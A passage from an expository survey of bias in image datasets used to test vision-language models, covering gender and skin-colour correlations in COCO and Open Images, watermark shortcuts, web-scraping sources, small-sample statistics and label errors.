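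*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that automates this kind of counting. The tool uses a collection's existing labels to list unusual patterns in the objects, people and places shown, and the user decides which patterns are a problem. In COCO, women were more often indoors, in shopping and dining scenes, and near furniture and appliances. Men were more often on sports fields, near water or snow, and with vehicles. In Open Images, cosmetics, dolls and washing machines were overrepresented with women, and rugby balls, beer and bicycles with men. Some of the correlation may come from the labelling. When people in Open Images were too small for anyone to make out their gender, annotators still labelled them male 69% of the time, especially on sports fields and in parks.

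Equal counts can hide a difference too. Women and men appear about equally often in Open Images with an organ, the musical instrument. But *REVISE* also estimates how close a person is to an object:

distance = (distance between their centres in the image) ÷ √(area of person × area of object).

Dividing by the areas accounts for distant things looking both smaller and closer together. By this measure, the men were nearer to the organ than the women were. Wang and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the men were usually playing the organ, while the women were often just in the same room. Sports uniforms show a similar pattern, with men playing outdoor sports such as baseball and women playing indoor sports such as basketball or wearing swimsuits.

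Checking labels one at a time can even get the direction of a gender skew wrong. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) point out that "unloading" and "indoors" are each skewed towards men in imSitu, but pictures of people unloading something indoors are skewed towards women. Men tend to be shown unloading packages outdoors, and women unloading laundry or dishes indoors. Combinations of labels are common, since 78.8% of COCO images contain more than one labelled object.

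Pictures of people in the same occupation can present them differently. *A survey on bias in visual datasets* (Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) cites 2015 research in which Google image searches for construction workers were more likely to show women in an unprofessional or sexualised way. The survey adds that the search engine may simply have indexed popular pages.

### Guessing gender from part of a picture

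Counting works only for things someone has labelled. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a method that needs no list of features. They hid part of each picture and trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the rest. If the classifier does better than chance on new pictures, something in the visible part must go along with gender.

They took gender labels for COCO from the captions and for Open Images from MIAP, leaving out MIAP images that showed people of both genders. They then made several altered versions of each collection. In one, a rectangle covered the person and left the background visible. In another, everything except the person was black. They trained a new ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each version and tested it on unseen images altered in the same way.

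Their score was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image labelled female a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen image labelled male. A classifier that has learned nothing scores 50%. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because 69.2% of the COCO images were labelled male and a program that always answered "male" would be right 69.2% of the time. The main results were as follows, with a dash where Meister and colleagues give no figure:

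| What remained of the image | COCO, AUC (%) | Open Images, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| The person, on black | 92.7 | – |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 | – |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| The person's outline, filled in white on black | 74.8 | – |
| The rectangle around the person, white on black | 58.0 | 62.2 |
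| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| The image shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| The average red, green and blue values | 58.0 | 59.1 |

Gender can be predicted almost as well from the person alone as from the whole picture. But the background still predicts gender when a rectangle covers the person completely. Prediction is better when the mask follows the person's outline, because its shape can still reveal hair length and clothing.

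A plain white rectangle marking the person's size and position in the frame also predicts gender. Meister and colleagues found that people labelled female filled 18% of the image on average in COCO, and those labelled male filled 13%. *REVISE* reports the opposite for COCO, with men filling 27% and women 14%. Neither paper explains the conflict. Meister and colleagues also found that women filled more of the image in Open Images, and their classifier linked larger, still poses with women and smaller, active poses with men. When they reduced each person to 17 points on the body, scaled to the same size and centred, pose alone predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0%.

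The colour result is the most striking, since three numbers per image contain no recognisable content. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the pictures labelled female are close-ups of people with lighter skin. When they shrank the images to 28 × 28 pixels, the AUC on COCO was about 62% with colour and 51.9%, close to chance, without it. At that size, the classifier must have relied mostly on colour and hardly at all on shapes.

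In the object test, a simple statistical model predicted gender from a list of which of COCO's 80 kinds of object were in each photograph. Skateboards, ties and snowboards pointed most strongly to men, and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears to women. Using only the 14 most gendered objects, the model reached an AUC of 72.1%. With objects picked at random, it still reached 66.8% using 30 and 58.0% using ten. Removing a few stereotyped objects would therefore leave much of the correlation in place.

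The patterns also partly carry over between collections. A classifier trained on COCO backgrounds, with a rectangle covering the person, had an AUC of 60.7% on Open Images, and one trained on Open Images had an AUC of 57.9% on COCO. Both scores are lower than those within each collection but above chance, so at least some of the correlations do not come from how one team gathered its pictures.

### The same test on four fairness benchmarks

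Hirota and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 on four benchmarks for gender bias in VLMs. They excluded pictures with multiple people, took equal numbers of women and men, and used 80% of the images for training, 10% for adjusting the classifier and 10% for testing. To isolate colour, they shrank each image to 8 × 8 pixels, and made a similar reduction for lighting. They used an automatic detector to list the objects, and blacked out the person to isolate the background. The percentages below are plain accuracy averaged over five runs, and random guessing would give 50%.

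| Benchmark | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 76.3 | 60.9 | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| FACET | 70.6 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 49.9 |
| MIAP | 73.3 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| PHASE | 81.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 60.1 |

The figures for objects are well above chance in every benchmark. The figures for colour are less certain in some of them. For example, the 56.3% for COCO has a margin of 3.9 points, and the final test used just over 300 images. PHASE has the strongest correlations for all four features and is the only benchmark where lighting predicts gender noticeably better than chance.

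Objects predict gender better than backgrounds do, even though most of the objects are in the background. This is probably partly because ties and handbags are on the person, so blacking out the person removes them from the picture but not from the list of objects. A few thousand pictures may also be too few for a classifier to learn much from raw backgrounds, whereas a list of objects is easier to learn from. If clothing and accessories account for part of the objects' predictive power, that part is not clearly spurious, because some people would count a tie as part of how a man presents his gender.

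### From a correct guess to a biased score

These experiments show that a feature differs between pictures of women and pictures of men, but not that a VLM responds to it. The colours that help a classifier guess gender may have no effect on a VLM's answer when it is asked whether someone could become a teacher. Meister and colleagues make no causal claims about the cues they found, and say that a cue may not affect a particular task and that any effect may be harmless.

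Accuracy does indicate how large a gap a feature could produce. Imagine a model that ignores the person and answers "yes" whenever the classifier would guess "man" from the background. If the classifier is right with probability A, averaged over equal numbers of women and men, then the imaginary model has

YGap = 2A − 1.

YGap would be 0.218 at the 60.9% accuracy for COCO backgrounds and 0.126 at the 56.3% for colour. The gaps that Hirota and colleagues measured on COCO were all smaller than 0.04 in either direction. Even a fairly weak correlation can therefore produce a gap of the usual size in a model that does not use gender. A real model would rarely follow a single feature so closely. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, an investigator has to alter the feature and run the model again. When Hirota and colleagues did this with objects and backgrounds, the bias scores often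 changed considerably.

A feature may still be related to gender even if a classifier using it predicts gender with only about 50% accuracy, because a better classifier or a larger collection might reveal a difference. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* makes this point about its own classifiers and treats their results as a lower bound on how much the labels reveal about gender.

### Skin colour and race

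There is less evidence on race than on gender. Meister and colleagues tested only gender, as did Hirota and colleagues, although PHASE also has labels for ethnicity. Much of the evidence on skin colour comes from COCO and from the labels that Zhao and colleagues collected for their 2021 study of captions. They used skin colour as a stand-in for race because it is visible, but acknowledged that it misses other aspects of race, such as how people identify themselves.

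The objects in COCO vary with people's skin colour. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appeared over 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people were in about seven times as many images, so these objects were nearly twice as common per image. *REVISE* reports that people with darker skin were more likely to appear in outdoor transport scenes, with motorcycles and buses, and less likely to appear in homes and hotels, with beds and couches. They also tended to be smaller and further from the centre of the picture.

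Geography probably accounts for part of this. Among the COCO images that *REVISE* could locate, 85.5% of those of lighter-skinned people came from North America and Europe, compared with 58.2% of those of darker-skinned people. Within the United States, 92.7% of the images of darker-skinned people came from urban areas, compared with 84.4% for lighter-skinned people. A model's response to the look of a street or house could therefore be mistaken for a response to skin colour.

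In a similar test for skin colour, Zhao and colleagues covered everyone in each picture with the picture's average colour and trained a classifier to guess from the rest whether the people were lighter-skinned or darker-skinned. Its AUC was 55.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50.5% to 60.3%. Meister and colleagues obtained 79.6% for gender in COCO with a similar mask. Scenes in COCO appear to be much less tied to skin colour than to gender, but the estimate for skin colour is imprecise because only 1,096 images showed darker-skinned people, and it applies only to COCO.

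The captions that people wrote for COCO also differ with the skin colour of the people pictured. Zhao and colleagues estimate that annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white. To see whether other differences in wording came from the scenes, they paired each picture of darker-skinned people with a picture of lighter-skinned people in surroundings as similar as possible, and kept the closest 40% of the pairs, which left 876 images. A classifier using the surroundings could no longer tell the two groups apart, but one using the captions could, with an AUC of 68.9%. A test based only on common words, with racial terms removed, still gave 61.8%. The captions for lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive in tone.

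This suggests that annotators describe people differently depending on skin colour, even in similar scenes. It is not conclusive, because the pairing ignored everything under the mask. If the people in a pair differed in clothing or activity, an annotator could have had good reason to describe them differently. The result still matters for tests that use captions, because matching the scenes would not make the captions equivalent.

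### Whether resampling can repair a collection

The obvious remedy is to change how often each kind of picture appears. Oversampling repeats pictures of rare combinations, such as men with hair dryers, and subsampling discards pictures of common ones. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as making each attribute equally common in all groups.

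Resampling can achieve this fairly well for labeled attributes. Wang and colleagues subsampled COCO so that no object appeared with one gender more than α times as often as with the other. Before resampling, a classifier predicted gender correctly from the object labels 67.7% of the time. This fell to 62.0% with α = 3, 56.8% with α = 2, and 53.2% with α = 1, the strictest setting. But that setting also cut the number of training images from 22,826 to 6,156. A test set cut this much would give less precise scores, especially for small groups.

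Wang and colleagues then trained models to recognise objects in the strictly balanced images. A separate classifier could correctly guess the gender of the person in a picture 63.2% of the time from a model's outputs, compared with 53.2% from the labels themselves. They attribute the difference to unlabelled features that still go along with gender in the pictures, such as children beside the women who are cooking. The experiment does not prove this, because the people were visible and the models may have picked up gender from their appearance.

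Hirota and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024. They trained models on COCO, then hid the people in the test images, so that any prediction of gender had to come from the surroundings or from a general tendency to answer "man" or "woman". A model trained on the original images predicted one gender 6.3 times as often as the other. Oversampling reduced the ratio to 3.8 and subsampling reduced it to 2.0, still above the even ratio of 1. Subsampling also reduced the model's average precision at recognising objects from 66.4% to 58.3%.

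These experiments concern training images, but the same limit applies to test images. Resampling to balance an attribute requires knowing which pictures contain it, and COCO has no labels for the colour of the light, the distance between a person and an object, or whether a woman near an organ is playing it. Even when every attribute is labelled and balanced, combinations of attributes can remain unbalanced. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang showed this with handwritten digits, which they split into two arbitrary groups and marked by turning corner pixels white. Each of three corners was white equally often in both groups, but 94% of the images with all three corners white belonged to the same group. With COCO's 80 kinds of object, there are over 3,000 possible pairs and over 80,000 possible sets of three, and most will appear in too few pictures to balance.

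Audit tools have the same weakness. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) notes that *REVISE* can report only on the labels that come with a collection, apart from a few features, such as scene type, that it estimates with other models. *GELDA* (2023) describes a later tool that uses language models and vision-language models to propose attributes and label them automatically. This tool covers more attributes, but it works best on collections with a narrow subject. Its labels also come from models that may associate certain objects with women or men.

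Another approach is to remove whatever reveals gender from the pictures. Meister and colleagues examined a method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that learns which pixels to delete. In COCO images, 76.8% of the pixels it deleted were in the background, and it deleted about a fifth of the background on average. The first figure is partly explained by the fact that backgrounds take up most of a typical picture. But an image missing a fifth of its background is a poor substitute for the original in testing whether a model can recognise what is in it. Meister and colleagues recommend keeping the pictures intact and reporting results separately for each group in each type of scene.

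## Web scraping, stock photography and the people who are missing

Most of the photographs in fairness benchmarks were taken for other purposes, such as remembering a holiday, illustrating an article or selling the picture. Researchers later collected them from the web, usually with automatic programs, a practice known as scraping. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 28 image datasets that appeared in fairness research between 2014 and 2021. Only eight were designed with fairness in mind, and seven of those contained pictures of people scraped from the web.

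### How a photograph reaches a test set

Several people make choices about a photograph before a tester sees it, and who they are depends on the source.

| Source | Who takes and publishes the picture | Who writes the words attached to it | What determines whether a researcher finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-sharing site | Photographers, many of them amateurs | The photographer, in titles and tags | The site's search, the researcher's query and often the licence |
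| Image search | Anyone with a website | The website's owner | The search engine's ranking |
| Captioned web pages | Anyone with a website | The page's author | Automatic filters that keep pictures with suitable text |
| Stock library | Photographers who hope to sell, and the library that accepts their work | The photographer or library, with buyers in mind | The library's ranking |

COCO's pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and PHASE's come from captioned web pages. The people in the pictures often have no say at any stage. Photographers on Flickr can allow reuse by choosing a Creative Commons licence, but Andrews and colleagues point out that this waives only copyright and is not consent from the person shown.

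Photographers and editors also choose how much of a person to show. Fabbrizzi and colleagues describe an analysis of pictures that accompanied articles about obesity on major US news sites between 2002 and 2009. The heads of 59% of the obese people were out of frame, compared with 6% of the others. Anyone who scraped those pages and kept only pictures with a visible face would therefore lose obese people far more often than others.

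### Image search and occupations

Image search is a convenient source for tests about jobs, because typing "nurse" or "lawyer" gives hundreds of pictures. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compares such results with the real workforce. The study covered 45 occupations and used the top 100 Google results from July 2013, according to the University of Washington's announcement, *Who's a CEO?* (2015), which the AI Incident Database reprints. Women were slightly underrepresented in the results on average, and substantially underrepresented for a few jobs, including chief executive.

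Kay and colleagues also found that search results somewhat exaggerated stereotypes, and that people rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype for a job. If a search engine learns from what its users prefer, this could plausibly push stereotypical pictures up the ranking, though the study did not measure that. The figures are more than a decade old, and search engines have changed since then.

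Taking equal numbers of women and men from the results for each job would still leave an age difference between them. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that pictures and videos from Google, Wikipedia and other sites show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. The study covered about 1.4 million images and videos and 3,495 occupational and social categories, according to a summary by Walsh for the University of California, and the difference was largest in high-status, high-earning occupations.

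In a balanced set of photographs of chief executives from the web, the women would therefore probably be younger than the men. If a model suggests lower salaries for younger-looking people, it will suggest lower salaries for the women in this set even if it ignores gender. Testers can label and check age, but this is harder to do for a confident pose or an expensive office.

### Stock photographs

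Stock libraries sell ready-made pictures to advertisers, publishers and companies. A typical stock photographer hires models, has them act out an activity and lights the scene evenly. Buyers have to recognise the subject from a small preview, so a doctor wears a stethoscope and a lawyer sits beside a gavel. The photographer adds keywords that buyers might search for, which can include the model's apparent ethnicity and age.

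Each of these habits could affect a bias test. Hired models may be younger and better groomed than most people in the jobs they portray. Obvious props could hide a bias, because an AI system may answer "doctor" for both a woman and a man with a stethoscope, but be less likely to give that answer for the woman in an ordinary snapshot. Props could also create a false gap if photographers give them to one group more often. Studio lighting matters only if it differs between groups, as lighting does between women and men in PHASE.

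Keywords affect which pictures a search finds and can attach a stereotype to a whole subject. Fabbrizzi and colleagues mention a well-known stock site where a search for "feminism" returned a picture of a woman apparently about to remove a man's head. This single example does not show how common such pictures are. The evidence on props is indirect. Hirota and colleagues found that hiding objects can change bias scores considerably, but they did not study stock photographs separately. The most direct measurements of any stock-photo feature are of watermarks.

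### Watermarks and other text

Stock companies watermark millions of preview pictures to discourage copying, according to Digital Trends' *Shutterstock defends its photos against Google's watermark-removal AI*. Image classifiers can learn to use such marks. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright notice in the corner of the picture. When the researchers added the notice to a picture of a sports car, the classifier called it a horse. A neural network trained for the same task relied on the animal's appearance instead.

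Watermarks can mislead neural networks too. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Li and colleagues added a transparent Chinese watermark to every picture in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, and tested a wide range of models on the results. Accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points on average. It fell from 76.1% to 49.4% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and by 3.6 to 4.9 points for three versions of CLIP. These versions of CLIP became 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons, which indicates that they too associated the watermark with cartons.

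The effect extends to other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random strings of characters to 998 pictures and checked which outputs of 20 ImageNet-trained networks could distinguish the marked pictures from the originals. As many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs in one network were sensitive to Chinese characters. The affected classes included "apron" and "broom", which have no natural connection with writing. Latin letters mainly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue.

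CLIP is especially likely to respond to text in pictures because it learns by matching pictures with captions, and words in a picture often help to identify the right caption. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), adding a logo to pictures of trucks reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP does much worse when pictures contain text, although larger versions do better. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, was robust to watermarks in *SwordBench* (2026). *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) shows that text and logos common on the web can also change what CLIP and LLaVA infer about a person, such as their age.

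These experiments establish that watermarks can change a model's output. A watermark distorts a comparison of women and men only if it is also more common on pictures of one gender, and none of these studies measured that. If a watermark changes the share of "yes" answers by d, and it appears on a share w(men) of the men's pictures and w(women) of the women's, it contributes

d × [w(men) − w(women)]

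to YGap. Suppose watermarks lower the share of "yes" answers by 5 points and appear on 10% of the men's pictures and 30% of the women's. The contribution is −0.05 × (0.10 − 0.30) = +0.01. This is small, but so were the gaps that Hirota and colleagues measured on COCO.

A tester could leave out pictures with watermarks, but the props, poses and lighting would remain. Engineers face a similar problem when they try to stop models from relying on such features. Li and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one feature often made it rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that real data contain several such features, and any collection of edited training images deals with only some of them.

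### VisBias, a benchmark built from image search

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a fairness benchmark from Google Images. They searched for combinations of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations, and kept ten pictures for each combination, 700 in total. Each picture's description had to name the person's race, gender and occupation.

This rule gives equal numbers but selects unusual pictures. The captions in COCO show that people seldom mention that someone is White, so pictures described as showing a "White female lawyer" are unlikely to be typical pictures of White female lawyers. Judging by how the pictures were chosen, the rule probably selects more pictures from stock libraries, which have a commercial reason to list a model's ethnicity.

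In one test, models described each picture 16 times, and Huang and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common for each group. Many of the words appear to name things in the pictures:

| Group | Some of the words that marked the group in models' descriptions |
|---|---|
| Asian | laptop, desk, statue, gavel, dessert |
| Black | fire, truck, peppers, burger, braids |
| Hispanic | books, bakery, engine, bridge, flag |
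| Middle Eastern | hijab, headscarf, kitchen, city, evening |
| White | pasta, seafood, wig, barrister, gown |

All five VLMs that gave full descriptions used "laptop" and "desk" unusually often for Asian people. The simplest explanation is that more of the Asian people in the collection were sitting at desks with laptops. Each racial group has only 20 pictures of cooks, so a few plates of pasta could put "pasta" on the list for White people. Describing each picture 16 times gives 11,200 descriptions per model but doesn't increase the number of pictures.

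Some of the pictures also show famous people. Gemini's descriptions included the surnames of Joel Embiid and Dirk Nowitzki, two stars of men's professional basketball. LLaVA consistently guessed higher incomes for men than for women. The top income bracket is correct for a famous basketball player, so accurate guesses could explain part of this gap.

Other results are harder to explain this way. The models used "doctor" more for men and "nurse" more for women, even though the collection has equal numbers of male and female doctors and of male and female nurses. The models may have been less willing to call a woman a doctor, or the pictures of female doctors may have contained fewer clues to their job. VisBias cannot separate these explanations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same general criticism in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals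 from Real Photos*. They say that tests on natural photographs such as VisBias are realistic, but that background, clothing, pose and lighting can vary along with the group.

### When test and training pictures share a source

Web pictures are also the main training material for VLMs, so a test picture may already be in a model's training data. For example, LLaVA's developers used COCO pictures to create many of its training conversations, and researchers also use COCO to measure LLaVA's gender bias. Using COCO's official test pictures does not necessarily avoid the problem. *A Case Study in Fairness Evaluation* (LaChance, Thong and colleagues, 2023) notes that the 2014 and 2017 versions of COCO contain the same images but divide them differently, so a training picture in one version can be a test picture in the other.

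A model that was trained on a test photograph might answer questions about it partly from what it learned from the caption. It is unclear how much this changes bias scores, or in which direction. Companies seldom publish their training images, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a commercial model was trained on the test photographs.

A test set that comes from the same source as the training set can hide a fault, even if the two sets share no pictures. The horse classifier seemed to work because the copyright notice was common throughout the collection. Roughly one fifth of the horse pictures carried it, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The fault can show up when the correlation is missing from the test, as it is for ImageNet's cartons. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared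 with 76% of pictures across all classes.

The training data for CLIP models contain the same kinds of pattern. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection of at least hundreds of millions of captioned images. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) detected social stereotypes in CLIP and found examples of them in a large collection used to train CLIP models. The models may have learned the stereotypes from the web, but finding them in both places does not prove this.

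*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) tested whether CLIP models share weaknesses that older tests miss. The researchers sorted animal pictures by background, such as polar bears on ice and polar bears on grass, and chose pairs of backgrounds where one CLIP model was much less accurate on the second than on the first. Other CLIP models with different designs and training data had the same weakness, while models trained on ImageNet were much less affected. The comparison with ImageNet models is somewhat unfair, because the backgrounds were chosen to be difficult for CLIP. The agreement among CLIP models is more informative, because it suggests that models learn similar correlations from different web collections. If so, several models giving the same biased-looking answer is weak evidence that gender or race itself caused it.

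### Who is missing

Coverage is the number of images a dataset holds for each group and each combination of group and setting. LaChance and colleagues examined it in the 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set. They wanted to test programs that locate a person's joints, so they kept the 919 images that showed one sufficiently large person. They discarded 262 of these because they could not judge the person's gender, age or skin tone, for example when only a hand was visible.

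Of the remaining 657 people, 434 were men and 223 were women. Only 56 appeared to be over 50. Lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 600 to 57, and only 17 of the images showed darker-skinned women. The table compares these images with the two face collections that Buolamwini and Gebru criticised.

| Share of people (%) | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
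|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 657 images | 60.0 | 31.4 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| IJB-A | 59.4 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 4.4 |
| Adience | 41.6 | 44.6 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

Adience has slightly more women than men, but about six lighter-skinned women for every darker-skinned woman.

Disability is harder to assess because collections seldom record it. LaChance and colleagues reviewed 20 collections used for locating people's joints and found that only three had gender or skin-tone labels. None recorded disability, weight or pregnancy, although all three can affect how a body looks or moves. A tester could not use these labels to measure how well a program works for wheelchair users or to count the wheelchair users in the collections.

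Information about region is also incomplete. The *REVISE* audit could locate only some of COCO's pictures, and most of those were from North America and Europe. Fabbrizzi and colleagues give the example of a collection of driving scenes from only four US cities. Fixed categories can exclude people too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the five racial groups in VisBias leave out Indigenous and multiracial people.

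### Why small groups mislead

Suppose a classifier makes 3 errors on 30 pictures of darker-skinned women. The measured error rate is 10%, but another 30 pictures could easily have given a different figure. A Wilson interval estimates the range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a measured rate p and n pictures, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

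where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.10 and n = 30, the centre is about 0.145 and the distance to each end is about 0.111. The interval therefore runs from about 3.5% to 25.6%, so the system might be excellent for this group or wrong a quarter of the time.

| Errors | Pictures | Measured error rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 30 | 300 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
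| 0 | 17 | 0% | 0% to 18.4% |
| 0 | 394 | 0% | 0% to 1.0% |

The last two rows use the numbers of darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in the COCO images. If a system made no errors on either group, that would be strong evidence of a low error rate for the men, but the error rate for the women could still be up to 18%. In VisBias, each combination of race, gender and occupation has ten pictures. If a model answers "yes" for five of them, the interval for its rate of "yes" answers runs from about 24% to 76%.

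Comparing many small groups also makes false alarms likely. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups and is tested on 30 pictures per group, the chance that a particular group shows an error rate of 20% or more is about 7%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 53%. A tester who reported only the worst group would therefore report at least double the true error rate more than half the time.

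LaChance and colleagues showed this instability in three real programs by repeatedly drawing 57 of the 600 pictures of lighter-skinned people and comparing the results with those for the 57 darker-skinned people. For two of the programs, which group appeared to be at a disadvantage depended on the draw. Some poses are easier than others, and a small sample can contain too many easy ones by chance.

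The Wilson interval covers only this kind of random error. It assumes that the pictures are independent, so it is too narrow if ten of them come from the same photo shoot. It also does not correct for differences in scene, so a narrow interval around a confounded gap can still be misleading.

### Why more scraping may not help

Collecting more pictures from the same source makes every group larger, which narrows the intervals, but it leaves the proportions roughly as they were. The number of pictures to expect for a combination is

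total pictures × share showing the group × share of those in the setting.

A tester needs about 680 pictures per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. COCO's 5,000 validation images contained 17 usable pictures of darker-skinned women, so finding 680 at the same rate would take about 200,000 images. If one in 20 of those women were in a kitchen, there would be only 34 kitchen pictures, and the comparison within kitchens would be almost as uncertain as the example with 30 pictures.

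Scraping can also miss the same people every time. Someone who never appears on Flickr will not appear in a larger sample from Flickr. Fabbrizzi and colleagues note that people who build face datasets often use automatic face detectors to find pictures. If a detector tends to miss darker-skinned faces, it will keep leaving them out however many pages are scraped.

Searching for rare combinations, such as "Black female firefighter", turns up more photographs of them. But it finds only pictures that someone described in those words, which brings back the problems of VisBias. Photographs of rare groups may come mainly from stock libraries and news stories, while those of common groups come from ordinary snapshots. The search would then fill the gap in coverage but make the image source a new confounder.

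## Errors and disagreements in the labels

Poor labels can make the measured gap between groups misleading, even in a collection with plenty of photographs of every group. Every fairness benchmark has group labels, which record who counts as a woman or as darker-skinned. Many also have answer labels, which record the correct output, such as whether someone is smiling, and some have labels for the scene.

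Labels can fail in three ways. Some are wrong, as when a collection lists a clean-shaven man as bearded. Others are open to reasonable disagreement, for example about whether a nose is pointy. A label can also record something other than what the test needs. An annotator who labels everyone in scrubs "nurse" has recorded clothing rather than jobs, and one who judges gender from a photograph has recorded how a person looks to a stranger, which may differ from how that person identifies. Fabbrizzi and colleagues use the term "label bias" for both errors and poorly defined categories, but the two problems need different remedies. Checking the photograph again can correct the beard label, but it can't settle what counts as pointy or reveal where someone works.

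### How wrong labels hide a gap or create one

Suppose a system makes errors on 12% of women and 4% of men, and 10% of the pictures in each labelled group actually show the other gender. The measured error rates are

women: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 4% = 11.2%

men: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%

The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. If a share a of one labelled group and a share b of the other are in the wrong group, then

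measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

The same formula applies to YGap, which is also a difference between two averages. The formula assumes that the system does equally well, on average, on mislabelled and correctly labelled people of the same true group.

a and b are shares of the labelled groups, so they depend on how common each group is. The COCO images that LaChance and colleagues used showed 600 lighter-skinned and 57 darker-skinned people. If annotators had put 5% of each group into the other, 30 lighter-skinned people would have joined about 54 darker-skinned people and made up 36% of the group labelled darker-skinned. An 8-point gap between the groups would then shrink to 5.1 points.

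Wrong group labels can also create a gap in measured error rates if they are more common in pictures that are difficult for the model. Suppose a test set contains 100 women and 100 men in clear view, with a 5% error rate for both, and 100 distant figures, half of them women, with a 30% error rate for both. If annotators call 69 of the distant figures men regardless of true gender, the rate that Wang and colleagues found in Open Images, the labelling alone produces a 4.3-point gap, with measured error rates of 15.2% for men and 10.9% for women.

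Wrong answer labels can create a gap even for a perfect model. If they are wrong for 1% of the men's pictures and 5% of the women's, a model that is always right will appear to have a 4-point gap. For a yes-or-no task with a true error rate e and a share q of wrong answer labels,

measured error rate = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q,

provided the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. If q is 5% for both groups, true error rates of 12% and 4% appear as 15.8% and 8.6%, and the gap shrinks to 7.2 points. Unequal label errors can also hide a gap. A group with a true error rate of 8% and 1% wrong labels has a measured rate of 8.8%, while a group with a true rate of 4% and 5% wrong labels has a measured rate of 8.6%.

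Errors in scene labels can make a model look biased when testers compare women and men in pictures with the same label. In the earlier example, a model that ignored gender classified 80% of people in kitchens and 40% of people in sports photographs as "caring", and women appeared in kitchens more often than men. Suppose 10% of the scene labels are wrong. Among pictures labelled "kitchen", 95% of the women's and 79% of the men's actually show kitchens, so the model classifies 78% of those women and 72% of those men as caring. Comparing only pictures labelled "kitchen" therefore still leaves a gap of about 6 points.

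| Labels with errors | Pattern of errors | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Unrelated to the model's output within each true group | Shrinks it |
| Group | More common where the model does badly | Can create, hide or reverse it |
| Answer | Equally common in both groups and unrelated to the model's mistakes | Shrinks it |
| Answer | More common in one group | Can create or hide it |
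| Answer | The same as the model's own mistakes | Hides those mistakes |
| Scene | Random errors | Leaves part of the scene's effect after matching |

Neutral questions have no answer labels, so only errors in group and scene labels affect them.

Random label errors can also distort results more for small groups. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the answer labels in test data and measured the change in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In every dataset, calibration changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. The data were tables and text, but the same reasoning applies to images. In a group of 17 pictures of darker-skinned women, one wrong answer label can change the measured error rate by about 6 percentage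 points.

### What audits of CelebA found

Each of CelebA's roughly 200,000 pictures has 40 true-or-false labels from a professional labelling company. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues asked two people to label 1,000 of the pictures independently. The two labellers agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on 3 pictures for eyeglasses, 23 for "male", 101 for blond hair, 377 for "attractive" and 512 for high cheekbones, which is about as many as coin tosses would produce.

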